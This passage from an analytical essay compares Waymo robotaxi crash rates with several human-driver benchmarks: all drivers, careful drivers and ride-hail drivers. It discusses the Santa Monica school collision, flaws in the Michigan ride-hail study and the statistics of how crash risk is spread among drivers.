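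Schumann and colleagues tuned the model by hand to match how people respond when a car in front brakes and when an oncoming car drifts across the road. They then tested it, without further tuning, on a third situation, in which a car turns right at an intersection without giving way. The model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of those measured for people in a Canadian driving simulator. Like those people, the model avoided most collisions when the turning car had first stopped, but often crashed when that car hadn't.

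ReD is a good model of how ordinary people respond when they are watching the road, but whether they respond well enough to count as "careful and competent" is a separate judgement. In a British simulator study, most participants crashed when an oncoming car headed straight for them, and ReD crashed in 82% of its runs. Allowing the model to consider ten times as many plans reduced this to 52%, but the researchers kept the more limited version because people can't consider that many options in an emergency.

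The published tests also begin with another vehicle causing a conflict, so they provide little evidence about anticipation. The researchers acknowledge that the model needs more work to represent how drivers perceive a pedestrian stepping into the road ahead, and to handle several road users hidden behind obstacles. An earlier model by some of the same researchers covered driving past obstacles that block the view, so the approach may extend to such cases. Four of the seven authors work for Waymo, but the company has released the code for non-commercial research, so outsiders can test the model.

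### The collision outside a school

A collision in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026 shows how much anticipation matters. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. At about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school and turned, empty, onto a side street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and ran across the road between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo car, which was travelling at 17 mph, braked and hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the curb with minor injuries.

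Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car slowed to under 6 mph before it touched her. According to Waymo's model, a "fully attentive human driver" in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo said the difference demonstrated its software's "material safety benefit". The Robot Report noted that the 14 mph figure is hard to verify because Waymo had not released a video.

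Koopman argues that this compares the car with the wrong driver, because a careful and competent one would have noticed the school traffic and slowed down before any child ran out. He considers a child appearing from between stopped vehicles an ordinary event, "a Friday at school dropoff". He told Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records, so safe driving clearly takes more than fast reactions.

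Waymo's published speeds are enough for a rough check of how much slower a prudent driver would have had to go. Assume that a person takes one second to react and then brakes at 0.7 g. For this person to hit the girl at 14 mph after starting at 17, she must have come into view about 9 metres (29 feet) ahead. Over the same distance, different starting speeds give these results:

| Driver | Starting speed | Speed at impact |
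|---|---|---|
| Waymo's car (reported) | 17 mph | under 6 mph |
| Attentive person (Waymo's model) | 17 mph | 14 mph |
| Attentive person (rough calculation) | 15 mph | about 8 mph |
| Attentive person (rough calculation) | 13 mph | no collision |

An attentive person driving at just under 14 mph would have stopped in time. Assuming a reaction time of 0.75 or 1.5 seconds instead changes that threshold by less than 1 mph. By the same arithmetic, Waymo's car would have stopped in time from about 16 mph. The calculation ignores that the girl might have been somewhere else by the time a slower car arrived, but it shows that driving a few miles per hour slower could have mattered as much as Waymo's faster reactions.

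How well Waymo's car performed depends on the benchmark. It did very well compared with an attentive driver who was also doing 17 mph, but an attentive driver who had already slowed to 13 mph would have missed the child it hit. In a comparison with the all-driver average, the collision only adds one injury crash to Waymo's count, with no assessment of how the car handled it.

The speed a careful driver would have chosen is less clear. The NTSB's facts, published after Koopman wrote, make the car look less careless than he feared, since it was going 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. But the crash happened only about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone, a distance the car would cover in less than two seconds at that speed. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the regulator's own investigation, mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked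 vehicles nearby. NHTSA is asking whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", which amounts to comparing it with a careful driver. The NTSB's investigation was still open in September 2026.

### Defining careful driving in advance

With hindsight, people can always say that a driver should have gone more slowly. Changing Lanes raises this as a serious problem for the professional-driver standard. Two good bus drivers may pass the same school at different speeds, and nobody thinks either is at fault. A court can decide after a crash what would have been reasonable, but an engineer has to program the car beforehand. If every injury counts as proof that the car was going too fast, no car can meet the standard.

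The author answers that hindsight isn't needed in the Santa Monica case, because any experienced driver would recognise the signs of a school drop-off. Aviation and medicine also judge professional discretion after accidents without treating every bad outcome as misconduct. The author is more worried that explanations given after each crash will become informal rules and then grounds for lawsuits, and that companies might respond by avoiding busy streets. The essay therefore recommends fixed rules for places where the danger is obvious in advance, such as school zones during opening hours and active construction sites. Elsewhere, companies would disclose what the car perceived and how it responded, and regulators would commit beforehand not to treat every injury as proof of fault.

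A higher standard can also lead to more deaths if it delays cars that are safer than the average. In the invented population described earlier, the car with 3 crashes per million miles beats the average of 3.8 but fails the careful-driver standard of 2. Keeping it off the road means about 80 more crashes for every 100 million miles it would have driven in place of a representative mix of drivers. Changing Lanes calls this the hardest objection to dismiss, but replies that the same reasoning would justify any car that beats the average, however badly it drove around children.

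The trade-off is greatest when cars must meet the careful-driver standard before entering the market. Waymo's reported injury crash rate is 82% below the all-driver benchmark. Taken at face value, that means a general delay would lead to many injuries that its cars could have prevented. Requiring the cars to pass schools at 13 mph during drop-off would affect only a small part of their driving, and they could stay on the road while Waymo made the change.

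## The case for comparing with taxi and ride-hail drivers

Like taxi, Uber and Lyft drivers, robotaxis work in busy parts of the city at all hours, stop where passengers want to get in or out, and drive empty to the next pickup. Waymo's all-driver benchmark also includes new drivers and people driving home from bars. Some researchers think it would be fairer to compare robotaxis with people who do the same work.

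Paid drivers differ from the public in ways that could push their crash rate up or down, so a ride-hail benchmark could be stricter or more lenient than the all-driver average. According to Uber's *US Safety Report* for 2021 and 2022, the company sets a minimum age, requires drivers to have held a licence for at least a year and checks for past drunk or reckless driving. Its drivers' cars are also newer, at 5 years old on average against 12 for all cars. But Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, point out that ride-hail drivers in San Francisco tend to be younger, are more often men and drive longer hours, all of which raises their risk.

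Public records are too coarse for comparing self-driving cars with taxi and ride-hail drivers. *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* (2023), from the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute, concludes that national datasets can't produce a crash rate suited to urban ride-hail driving.

### The Michigan estimate

The main attempt to fill this gap was a study by UMTRI, the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, General Motors and Cruise, then GM's robotaxi company. Carol Flannagan of UMTRI was the lead author. The paper came out in September 2023 but covers driving from 2016 to 2018.

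The researchers put recording equipment in two fleets of ride-hail cars in San Francisco. UMTRI's fleet had 1,149 cars and drove about 5.4 million miles. Virginia Tech's had 89 cars with more precise instruments and drove about 416,000 miles. Some cars belonged to both fleets, so the combined total was 5.6 million miles after removing double counting and excluding some of the city's faster roads. Kusano and colleagues explain that in such studies, software searches the recordings for events such as hard braking or swerving, and people then review the video to find the crashes.

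UMTRI's fleet had 36.2 recorded crashes per million miles and Virginia Tech's had 50.5. Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* gives an estimate of 64.9, which is higher than both because Cruise developed a statistical model to add crashes the instruments missed.

Researchers can estimate how many crashes went unrecorded by comparing the lists from two detection systems. Suppose one system detects 20 crashes in a group of cars, another detects 10, and 8 crashes appear on both lists. The first system caught 8 of the second system's 10, so it probably catches about 80% of all crashes. The true total is then about 20 ÷ 0.8 = 25, although the two lists contain only 22 different crashes. Cruise's model is more elaborate, but it also uses cars that both systems monitored.

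The method depends on recognising when two records describe the same crash. If analysts in the example matched only 6 of the 8 shared crashes, their estimate would rise from 25 to 33. Chen and Shladover suspect this kind of error in the Michigan study, because records that didn't line up exactly may have described the same crash. They also say the researchers had a "high confidence" crash rate for a small part of San Francisco but used a different, higher rate for the whole city. Both problems would make human drivers look worse, though Chen and Shladover don't estimate by how much.

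Much of the estimate depends on the model. A rate of 64.9 crashes per million miles over 5.6 million miles means about 364 crashes, but the two fleets recorded at most 217, so at least 40% of the estimated crashes were not detected by any instrument. Both systems monitored the same cars for only about 228,000 miles, in which even the full estimated rate would produce about 15 crashes. That is little data to support such a large correction, particularly when the company that built the model planned to use the result to judge its own cars.

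### What the Michigan study counted as a crash

The estimate is also high because the researchers counted very minor events. The lowest of the three severity grades they counted included curb strikes and cars leaving the road without damage. Few drivers would call these events crashes or report them to the police.

Kusano and colleagues give San Francisco's all-driver rate as 5.86 police-reported crashes per million miles, or 10.49 after correcting for unreported ones. The Michigan rate is 11 times the first figure and 6 times the second. Kusano and colleagues could not determine how much of the gap comes from the definition of a crash, local differences in reporting or the drivers themselves. The definition probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because an earlier national study of ordinary drivers used the same severity scale and found 20.2 crashes per million miles. But that study included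 freeways and quieter places than San Francisco, so it doesn't show that ride-hail drivers are three times as dangerous.

The choice of benchmark can reverse the result for the same cars. In Waymo's first 1.76 million driverless miles in San Francisco, its crash rate was 70% below the Michigan ride-hail rate but 57% above the corrected all-driver rate. The 57% difference was just short of statistical significance.

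The study's figure for harder impacts is more reliable. Cruise counted 66 crashes with a "meaningful risk of injury", or 11.8 per million miles. These were roughly impacts of 5 mph or more, plus any collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. The two systems agreed about crashes of this severity, so the figure needed no correction for missed crashes. Over the same 1.76 million miles, Waymo had 8.0 crashes per million miles in which either vehicle's speed changed by at least 1 mph. That rate is about a third lower, even though Waymo's threshold includes gentler impacts. But it comes from only 14 crashes, so the difference could be due to chance.

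### Uber drivers, Waymo and Cruise in San Francisco

Chen and Shladover, of the University of California, Berkeley, looked for a benchmark in public records instead. California's Public Utilities Commission regulates both ride-hail companies and robotaxi services, and requires ride-hail companies to report their trips and crashes. For 2020, Uber's files were complete enough to use. They covered 2,158 crashes over 139 million miles of trips within San Francisco, or 15.5 crashes per million miles, less than a quarter of the Michigan estimate.

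Chen and Shladover compared this with three kinds of automated driving in the city. Test cars with a human supervisor had 15.7 crashes per million miles, almost the same rate as Uber's drivers. Waymo's driverless cars had 14.1, based on 14 crashes in just under a million miles between September 2022 and August 2023. Cruise's driverless cars had 60.5, based on 44 crashes in 727,000 miles, with a rate of 58.6 in the pilot service and 63.9 in the paid service.

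| Human benchmark in San Francisco | Crashes per million miles | Waymo at 14.1 | Cruise at 60.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan study, final estimate | 64.9 | 78% lower | 7% lower |
| Virginia Tech fleet, recorded crashes | 50.5 | 72% lower | 20% higher |
| UMTRI fleet, recorded crashes | 36.2 | 61% lower | 67% higher |
| Uber drivers, 2020 | 15.5 | 9% lower | 3.9 times as high |
| All drivers, corrected for unreported crashes | 10.5 | 34% higher | 5.8 times as high |

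Comparing with Uber's crash rate changes the conclusion about Cruise the most. Cruise had announced that it had 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers over its first million driverless miles, but its cars crashed at about four times Uber's rate. Waymo looks about as safe as ride-hail drivers instead of much safer. It had only 14 crashes, so its true rate could have been anywhere from half to one and a half times Uber's.

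The Cruise result is also uncertain. The company had already announced its millionth driverless mile, but the state records for San Francisco contained only 727,000. If some of the missing miles were also in the city, Chen and Shladover's rate is too high. Even so, 44 crashes in a million miles would be nearly three times Uber's rate.

Reporting is a bigger problem, because an Uber driver may not report a scraped bumper. Chen and Shladover acknowledge that the true human rate is therefore probably above 15.5. But their method may also overstate the rate, because they counted mileage only for trips that began and ended in San Francisco, while they counted Uber crashes by where they happened. A crash in the city on the way to the airport could therefore be counted without the trip's mileage.

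The driverless cars also did more of their driving at night than Uber's drivers did. Chen and Shladover thought this favoured the cars, because the streets are emptier at night. But Scanlon and colleagues later found that human crash rates per mile peak between midnight and 4 a.m., at two to six times the overall average. Some of those crashes happen because people are drunk or tired. A computer is never drunk or tired, but a robotaxi still has to share the road with people who are.

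These are early results, and Chen and Shladover say their samples were too small to show whether the automated cars were safer than people. Waymo has since driven far more, but GM closed Cruise in December 2024 after a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian 20 feet, according to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026).

### Whether ride-hail drivers are safer than average

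People often assume that ride-hail drivers are safer than the public because they drive for a living and can't drink at work. Uber's data support the point about drinking. The company reports that 153 people died in 2021 and 2022 in crashes connected with its rides. A third of the deaths involved a drunk driver, who in every case was from outside the Uber platform. In 93% of the deaths involving speeding, the person speeding was also from outside the platform.

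Uber's overall death rate was 0.87 per 100 million miles, 36% below the national rate of 1.35. Uber warns against comparing the two directly. Nearly all the deaths in its figures happened in urban areas, while the national rate includes rural roads, which are deadlier per mile. Uber's rate also benefits from newer cars, which protect people better. But the way the rates are calculated makes Uber look worse. If someone dies in a collision between an Uber car and another car, Uber counts the whole death against only its own miles, while the national figure spreads it over the miles of both cars. Uber's advantage has also shrunk. In 2017 and 2018, its death rate was about half the national one.

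The San Francisco data on less serious crashes are mixed. Of the 2,158 Uber crashes, 518 involved an alleged injury, or 3.7 per million miles. The all-driver rate in the city was 3.98 from police records alone and 5.82 with the correction for unreported crashes. Uber's drivers therefore had an injury-crash rate between 6% and 36% below average. But their rate for crashes of all severities was 48% higher than the corrected all-driver rate. Perhaps people report more minor damage when they can claim from a large company. The Uber data also come from 2020, when the pandemic had emptied many streets, while the all-driver data come from 2022.

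Ride-hail drivers may well be somewhat safer than average in terms of injuries, but there is little sign that they are several times safer. Cruise's assumption that human drivers were mainly responsible for half of their crashes also looks doubtful. Uber's files list its own driver as mainly responsible in 23% of cases and the claimant in 55%, with the rest undetermined. Uber has a financial interest in those judgements, so its drivers' real share may be higher.

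Waymo's latest rate of any-injury crashes in the San Francisco area is 0.67 per million miles, 82% below the rate of 3.7 for ride-hail drivers in Uber's files. Both rates include alleged injuries, but the comparison is rough because they come from different years and Waymo's area now extends beyond the city. An error of 20% or 30% in the Uber figure would not change which is lower.

### The data a proper comparison needs

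Waymo replies that public data on paid drivers' crashes and mileage don't exist. Chen and Shladover found both numbers, but only for one company in one city in one year, and without a consistent measure of crash severity. Lyft's 2020 files were only 30% complete, and Uber's heavily redacted 2021 files were no better.

Waymo is right that it can't publish another company's records. But Chen and Shladover report that Waymo and Cruise, like Uber and Lyft, asked the state commission to redact most of the data they submitted, and that the commission agreed. Chen and Shladover wanted the commission to lift the redactions for both human and automated services. Insurance records could also help, but Waymo's early study with Swiss Re used private car policies as its benchmark, so it doesn't show how Waymo's cars compare with paid drivers.

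A useful dataset would give ride-hail mileage by area and hour on the kinds of road that Waymo uses. It would have to include the miles between passengers, because Waymo's mileage includes them. It would also need to identify which crashes injured someone, set off an airbag or led to a police report, so that researchers could apply the same definitions to Waymo and ride-hail crashes.

Uber has already shown that some of this is practical for deaths. The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road safety offices, checked Uber's records against the federal database of fatal crashes, using the time, location and vehicle identification number. It confirmed all 127 fatal crashes in Uber's count. If Uber and Lyft allowed a similar check against state police records of injury crashes and released the corresponding mileage, researchers could calculate a ride-hail benchmark in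 the same units as Waymo's all-driver benchmark.

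## How unevenly crash risk is spread among drivers

Whether we compare Waymo with all drivers, careful drivers or taxi drivers matters only if some driving is much more dangerous than the rest. Several studies have measured how concentrated crash risk is, and their results limit how much of Waymo's 82% advantage could come from including the worst driving in the human average.

### Sorting drivers by risk

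Police records don't show how far each driver went without a crash, so researchers who want to compare individuals use instrumented cars, as the Michigan study did. An early American example was the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study. A later analysis sorted its drivers into three groups by how often they crashed or nearly crashed. About 6% were high-risk, with 3.95 crashes or near-crashes per 1,000 miles. Another 12% had 1.75, and 84% had 0.39 (the shares add up to 102%).

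The riskiest group's rate was ten times that of the safest. If all the drivers covered the same distance, the average would be 0.76, about twice the rate of the large safe group. The riskiest 6% would account for 31% of the events, and the two riskier groups together would account for 58%. At least one later paper puts the riskiest group's share at 65%, but that fits these rates only if that group drove about a fifth of all the miles.

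Most of these events were near misses. Even the safest group had 390 per million miles, about 100 times Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes, and people who often brake hard at the last moment don't necessarily cause proportionally more injuries. The analysis also used the same events to group drivers and to describe the groups, so some people probably landed in the highest-risk group through bad luck. Some of the difference was real, however, because age, personality and the number of less serious incidents all helped predict a driver's risk.

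Following the same people over time is a better way to find lasting differences. *Variability in Crash/Near-Crash Risk Among Novice Drivers* (Guo, Simons-Morton and colleagues, 2013) followed teenagers through their first 18 months of driving. The high-risk group stayed dangerous throughout and the low-risk group stayed safe. The middle group improved from 8.8 crashes and near-crashes per 10,000 km in the first three months to 0.8 in the fourth quarter, then rose again to 3.2 in the fifth. So some teenagers become safer with experience, while others seem to learn little from it. The three groups did not differ in personality, which suggests that an insurer or regulator would struggle to identify the dangerous drivers in advance.

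### How much of a driving record is luck

Injury crashes are much rarer than near misses. At Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, someone who drives 13,000 miles a year would average one about every 20 years (3.77 × 0.013 ≈ 0.05 a year). A single year's record is therefore very weak evidence of how well anyone drives.

Statisticians separate luck from real differences with the Poisson-gamma model, which has two layers. Each driver has a personal long-run crash rate, and the number of crashes in any one year varies randomly around it according to a Poisson distribution. The personal rates themselves follow a gamma distribution, a curve that starts at zero and has a long tail of high-risk drivers. A number called the shape, *k*, sets how unequal the drivers are. A large *k* means that they are nearly all alike, and a small *k* means that a few are far more dangerous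 than the rest. If the average driver has *μ* crashes a year, the variance of the yearly counts, a measure of how much they differ between drivers, is

variance = μ + μ²/k.

The first term is the variance due to luck, and the second is the variance due to real differences between drivers. The three groups in the 100-Car study correspond to a *k* of roughly 0.7. Taking *k* = 1 for simplicity, the variance is 0.049 + 0.0024, so luck accounts for about 95% of it.

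If 10,000 people all have the same risk, about 478 of them are in an injury crash in a typical year, including 12 who are in more than one. If their risk varies with *k* = 1 and the average stays the same, the numbers are 467 and 22. A year of crash records therefore looks nearly the same for two very different populations. In both, fewer than 5% of drivers have all of the year's injury crashes, so such a figure doesn't show that a small group of bad drivers is to blame.

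The model also gives a way to learn from a record. After *n* crashes in *T* years, a driver's expected rate is

average rate × (k + n) / (k + Tμ).

With *k* = 1, a driver who had an injury crash last year has twice the expected rate of one who did not, but still has a 91% chance of avoiding one next year. Twenty years without an injury crash lower a driver's expected rate only to about 1.9 per million miles, which is half the average but nearly three times the 0.67 that Waymo reports for its cars. Reaching Waymo's rate would take about 94 crash-free years. Minor crashes and traffic tickets are more frequent, so counting them would provide evidence sooner, but twenty years without an injury crash do not show that a driver is safer than a Waymo car.

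### Careful people and careful moments

The model gives each driver one fixed crash rate, but a person's risk also changes during a trip. The best evidence comes from the second Strategic Highway Research Program, a much larger project that recorded more than 3,500 volunteers over 35 million miles at six American sites. According to the AAA Foundation's *Prevalence of Drowsy-Driving Crashes*, the program recruited extra young and old drivers, so its age mix differs from that of ordinary traffic.

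Dingus, Guo and Hankey (2016), in *Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data*, studied 905 crashes from this project that caused injury or property damage. They compared video from just before each crash with nearly 20,000 clips of ordinary driving. Drivers were doing something distracting in 68.3% of the crashes and 51.9% of the ordinary clips. The odds of distraction were 2.15 (0.683 ÷ 0.317) before a crash and 1.08 (0.519 ÷ 0.481) in ordinary driving. The ratio of these odds is about 2, which means that distraction roughly doubled the risk of a crash, because crashes are rare.

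Strong emotion and speeding raised the risk much more. Virginia Tech's *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database* (2016) reports that drivers who were visibly angry, sad or upset had nearly ten times the crash risk of drivers who were alert, attentive and sober. Those driving well above the speed limit had about 13 times the risk.

People in these data were distracted more than half the time they were driving, so distraction can't be confined to a small reckless minority. This makes it harder to separate good drivers from bad ones. A benchmark that excludes distracted driving would omit more than half of all driving, including much of the driving done by ordinarily careful people.

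The figures for errors are less reliable than those for distraction. Young's re-analysis, *Adjusted Crash Odds Ratio Estimates of Driver Behavior Errors*, separated two behaviors that the original speeding estimate had combined. Breaking the speed limit multiplied the risk by 5.4, while driving too fast for the conditions but within the limit multiplied it by 71.5. Young also found that counting speeding drivers who were making other errors at the same time had inflated the original result by about 30%, while leaving distracted drivers in the comparison had reduced it by about half.

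Hindsight probably accounts for part of the 71.5. The project's definition of an error included whatever the driver did "to cause or contribute to the crash". An analyst who has just watched a car slide off a wet bend has good reason to conclude that it was going too fast, but may not flag the same speed in an uneventful clip.

Breath tests are more objective. For *Drug and Alcohol Crash Risk* (2016), Lacey, Kelley-Baker and colleagues sent teams to crashes in Virginia Beach for 20 months and tested more than 3,000 drivers. A week after each crash, they returned to the same spot at the same hour and tested two other drivers going the same way. This design largely removes differences in place and time, unlike the comparison with ordinary video clips.

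Adjusted for age and gender, the crash risk of drivers with a breath alcohol level of .05 was 2.07 times that of drivers who had drunk nothing. The risk was 3.93 times as high at .08, the legal limit in most of the United States, 12 times as high at .15, and 23 times as high at .20 or more. Only 3.4% of drivers who had crashed and 0.7% of those who hadn't were at .05 or above.

Lacey and colleagues found that drivers who tested positive for marijuana had 25% higher odds of crashing, but the difference disappeared after they adjusted for age, gender, ethnicity and alcohol. Among age, gender and ethnicity, only age had a significant effect of its own. Much of the drug's apparent danger therefore seems to have come from the age of its users.

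Drowsiness is harder to measure because a driver who dozes off is usually awake by the time the police arrive. In official figures, drowsiness accounts for 1% to 2% of crashes, but researchers widely regard figures based on police reports as substantial underestimates (AAA Foundation, 2024).

### How much the mix can explain

A short formula tests whether these differences are large enough to account for Waymo's lead. Suppose some part of human driving has a share *c* of all the crash involvements and a share *m* of all the miles. Leaving it out removes *c* from the top of the crash rate and *m* from the bottom, so

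rate of the remaining drivers = average rate × (1 − c) / (1 − m).

For the remaining drivers to match Waymo, this has to equal 0.67 when the average is 3.77. With 10% of the miles excluded, *c* is 1 − 0.9 × 0.67 ÷ 3.77, or 84%, the same as in the earlier example with two groups of drivers. The result depends little on the 10%. If the excluded drivers covered only 1% of the miles, they would still have to account for 82% of the crashes, and if they covered half, 91%. The requirement never falls below 82%, whatever the value of *m*, because the excluded drivers' share of crashes has to be at least as large as the percentage gap between Waymo's rate and the average.

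The calculation still counts the remaining drivers' crashes with excluded drivers. If a drunk driver hits a sober one, the sober driver's involvement stays in the benchmark. This is the right comparison for Waymo's cars, because they also share the road with drunk drivers.

The IIHS figures give a similar requirement. For human drivers to match the IIHS injury crash rate for Waymo once 10% of their miles are excluded, those miles would have to account for 83% of human crash involvements. For all police-reportable crashes, the share would be 71%. If Waymo did not adjust its injury benchmark for unreported crashes, the share for injury crashes would be 76%.

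The table applies the formula to the measured shares, assuming in each case that the average is 3.77.

| Driving left out | Share of crashes | Share of driving | Rate of the rest, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breath alcohol of .05 or more | 3.4% | 0.7% | 3.67 |
| Impaired drivers in the instrumented cars | 7.0% | 1.9% | 3.57 |
| Riskiest 6% of drivers in the 100-Car study | 31% | 6% | 2.78 |
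| Distracted driving | 68.3% | 51.9% | 2.48 |
| Driving with an error, revised count | 50.7% | 8.1% | 2.02 |
| Riskiest 18% of drivers in the 100-Car study | 58% | 18% | 1.94 |
| Driving with an error, original count | 73.7% | 9.0% | 1.09 |
| Any distraction, error or impairment | about 90% | 52% to 63% | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| *Needed to match Waymo* | *84%* | *10%* | *0.67* |

Removing drunk drivers barely changes the average crash rate. The Virginia Beach tests covered the times and places where crashes happened, so drivers at .05 or above may account for less than 0.7% of all miles. Even if their share were close to zero, the rate for everybody else would be only 3.4% below the average. The result for impaired drivers in the instrumented cars is less certain, because Young lists 154 impaired drivers among the 905 crashes in the original data, which is 17%, but prints the share as 6.4%. The table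 uses the revised database, where the count and the percentage match. With 17%, the rate for everybody else would still be 3.19.

Alcohol probably matters more for injury crashes than the table suggests, because two-thirds of the crashes in Virginia Beach damaged only property and drunk drivers tend to have more severe crashes. The risk of fatal crashes is spread even more unevenly. To allow for alcohol's larger role, suppose, as an extreme case, that 10% of all miles were driven at a blood alcohol concentration of .20 or above, with 23 times the crash risk. The other 90% would then have a rate of 1.17 per million miles, still 74% above Waymo's.

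Leaving out the riskiest drivers has a larger effect, but without the riskiest 18% in the 100-Car study, the rate for the others is still 1.94, almost three times Waymo's. Even that figure is probably too low, because luck partly determined which drivers were sorted into the lower-risk group.

Only the benchmark that excludes distraction, error and impairment comes close to Waymo's rate. Dingus and colleagues found at least one of these factors in almost 90% of crashes. Drivers are distracted during 52% of driving, and at most 63% of driving involves any of the three factors. The rest, which is alert, sober and free of mistakes, has about 0.8 to 1.0 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate is 15% to 34% lower, a much smaller lead than 82%.

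That estimate is too rough to show whether Waymo's cars are safer than flawless human drivers. It applies shares from mostly minor crashes to injury crashes, and it measures driving by time instead of miles. Analysts also looked for the driver's contribution to each crash in hindsight, which makes flawless driving look safer than it is. On the revised count, errors preceded only half of the crashes, so the share with any driver-related factor may be well below 90%, which would raise the estimated crash rate for flawless driving.

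The worst drivers explain only part of Waymo's safety advantage. Ordinary people's bad moments explain much more of it, but if the benchmark excludes those moments, no real person meets it for a whole year.

Other people's mistakes also limit how safe a careful driver can be. Over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, human drivers would have had about 169 rear-end injury crashes and 404 injury crashes at intersections. If a careful driver caused none of these but was still the innocent party in half of them, those two types alone would give a rate of 1.06 injury crashes per million miles, well above Waymo's rate of 0.67 for all crash types combined. Careful drivers avoid some of these collisions by anticipating them, so their real rate could be lower, but they would have to be very good at it to match Waymo's.

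### The claim about the safest drivers

In January 2026 a more specific claim circulated, that some people already drive more safely than Waymo's cars. TBPN Digest's *Waymo is 5x safer than the average driver* (2026), from a site that summarises a technology talk show, gives the example of a married, college-educated 60-year-old woman driving a large luxury SUV in Massachusetts on a Tuesday morning. It puts her rate at about 0.5 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.75 for Waymo and 4 for human drivers in general. Its example at the other extreme is an unmarried 18-year-old man with a drunk-driving record, driving a Dodge Challenger in rural Mississippi at midnight on a Saturday, whose risk it puts at about 40 times hers.

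TBPN Digest attributes the data to NHTSA but names no author and shows no dataset or calculation for the 0.5. It describes the woman as a "synthetic cohort" made by "stacking" low-risk characteristics. That suggests someone lowered the average rate by multiplying it by separate factors for her age, marital status, education, car, state and the time of day, rather than counting crashes among actual women who fit the description.

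Multiplying discounts works only if each one measures a separate effect. These characteristics overlap, since people of 60 are more likely than teenagers to be married and less likely to be out at midnight. An invented population shows what can go wrong. Let the time of day be the only thing that affects crashes, with 2 per million miles by day and 8 at night. Older people do 90% of their driving by day and younger people do 50%, and both groups drive the same total distance. The rates are then

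older drivers: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.6
younger drivers: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 5.0
average: 3.8

Older drivers have 68% of the average crash rate, and daytime driving has 53%. Multiplying the average rate of 3.8 by both percentages gives about 1.4 for an older person driving by day, but that person's true rate is 2. Older people have fewer crashes only because they do more of their driving by day, so the calculation counts the effect of daytime driving twice. If married people and graduates also do 90% of their driving by day, and everyone else does 50%, applying those two reductions as well lowers the estimate to 0.64. That is below Waymo's rate, although nobody in this population ever has a rate below 2.

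Multiplying the discounts for two characteristics can also make a driver look too dangerous, if the characteristics reinforce each other. The only way to find out their combined effect is to count the crashes and miles of people who have all the characteristics.

That would take about 40 million miles of driving to produce just 20 injury crashes, at a rate of 0.5 per million miles. If a woman with this profile drives 13,000 miles a year, a twentieth of them on Tuesday mornings, she would need more than 60,000 years to cover that distance on Tuesday mornings. Even then, the 95% interval would run from about 0.3 to 0.8 crashes per million miles, so researchers still couldn't tell her rate from Waymo's.

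The comparison also sets her quietest hours against all of Waymo's driving, which includes Saturday nights in San Francisco. Waymo's rate varies by city, from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, and probably by hour as well. A fair comparison would need Waymo's rate in conditions like hers, such as a Tuesday morning in Massachusetts.

Some drivers, at some times and in some places, may well have fewer injury crashes per mile than Waymo's cars. But the 0.5 figure is not evidence of how many such drivers there are, or of whether this woman is one of them.

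### Why most drivers can be safer than average

It is normal for most drivers to have a below-average crash rate, because a few very dangerous drivers pull the average up. In the 100-Car study, the 84% of drivers in the safest group had about half the average rate. But most drivers can't be safer than the median driver, the one in the middle when everybody is ranked by risk. TBPN Digest confuses the average with the median when it concludes from a comparison with the average that Waymo outperforms "median human drivers".

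The Poisson-gamma model shows how the proportions change as drivers' crash risks become less equal. The last column gives the share of drivers whose long-run crash rate would be below 0.67 if the average were 3.77 and everyone drove the same distance.

| Shape *k* | Drivers safer than average | Crashes involving the riskiest 10% | Drivers safer than Waymo's reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (more equal) | 59% | 25% | 5% |
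| 1 | 63% | 33% | 16% |
| 0.5 (less equal) | 68% | 44% | 33% |

With *k* at 1, Waymo's cars are safer than about five drivers in six, and with *k* at 0.5, they are safer than two in three. Both figures are probably too low, because the gamma curve includes drivers with crash rates close to zero, and even the best drivers can be hit by someone else. The table also shows that a car with a crash rate 82% below average isn't necessarily safer than 82% of drivers, because the two percentages measure different things and match only by coincidence.

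For the riskiest tenth of drivers to have 84% of the crashes, *k* would have to be below 0.1. A driver with one injury crash last year would then have more than 11 times the expected crash rate of a driver with none, compared with twice the rate when *k* is 1. Insurers could determine which value of *k* is closer to the truth, since they have records of which customers crash again over many years.

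People's opinions of their own driving are a poor guide to their crash risk. In *Are We All Less Risky and More Skillful Than Our Fellow Drivers?* (1981), the psychologist Ola Svenson asked American and Swedish students to compare themselves with the other participants, and 88% of the Americans and 77% of the Swedes placed themselves in the safer half. At most half of a group can be safer than its median driver, even if a few members drive terribly, so many of the students must have been wrong.

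Experience does little to correct drivers' misjudgments of their own safety. Someone with three times the average crash rate still has a 48% chance of driving for five years without an injury crash, and could easily take that record as proof of being a safe driver.

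## Whether to count crashes, vehicles, people or drivers

On January 19, 2025, a driverless Waymo car was waiting at a red light in San Francisco with another car behind it when an SUV hit them at high speed. According to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*, the pileup involved six cars, killed one person and injured five. It can be counted as one crash, six crashed vehicles or six casualties. It adds one to Waymo's injury-crash count, and the other five cars count towards the human rate. Each way of counting gives a different rate per mile, and none of these rates accounts for the Waymo car being stationary when it was hit.

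### Crashes and crashed vehicles

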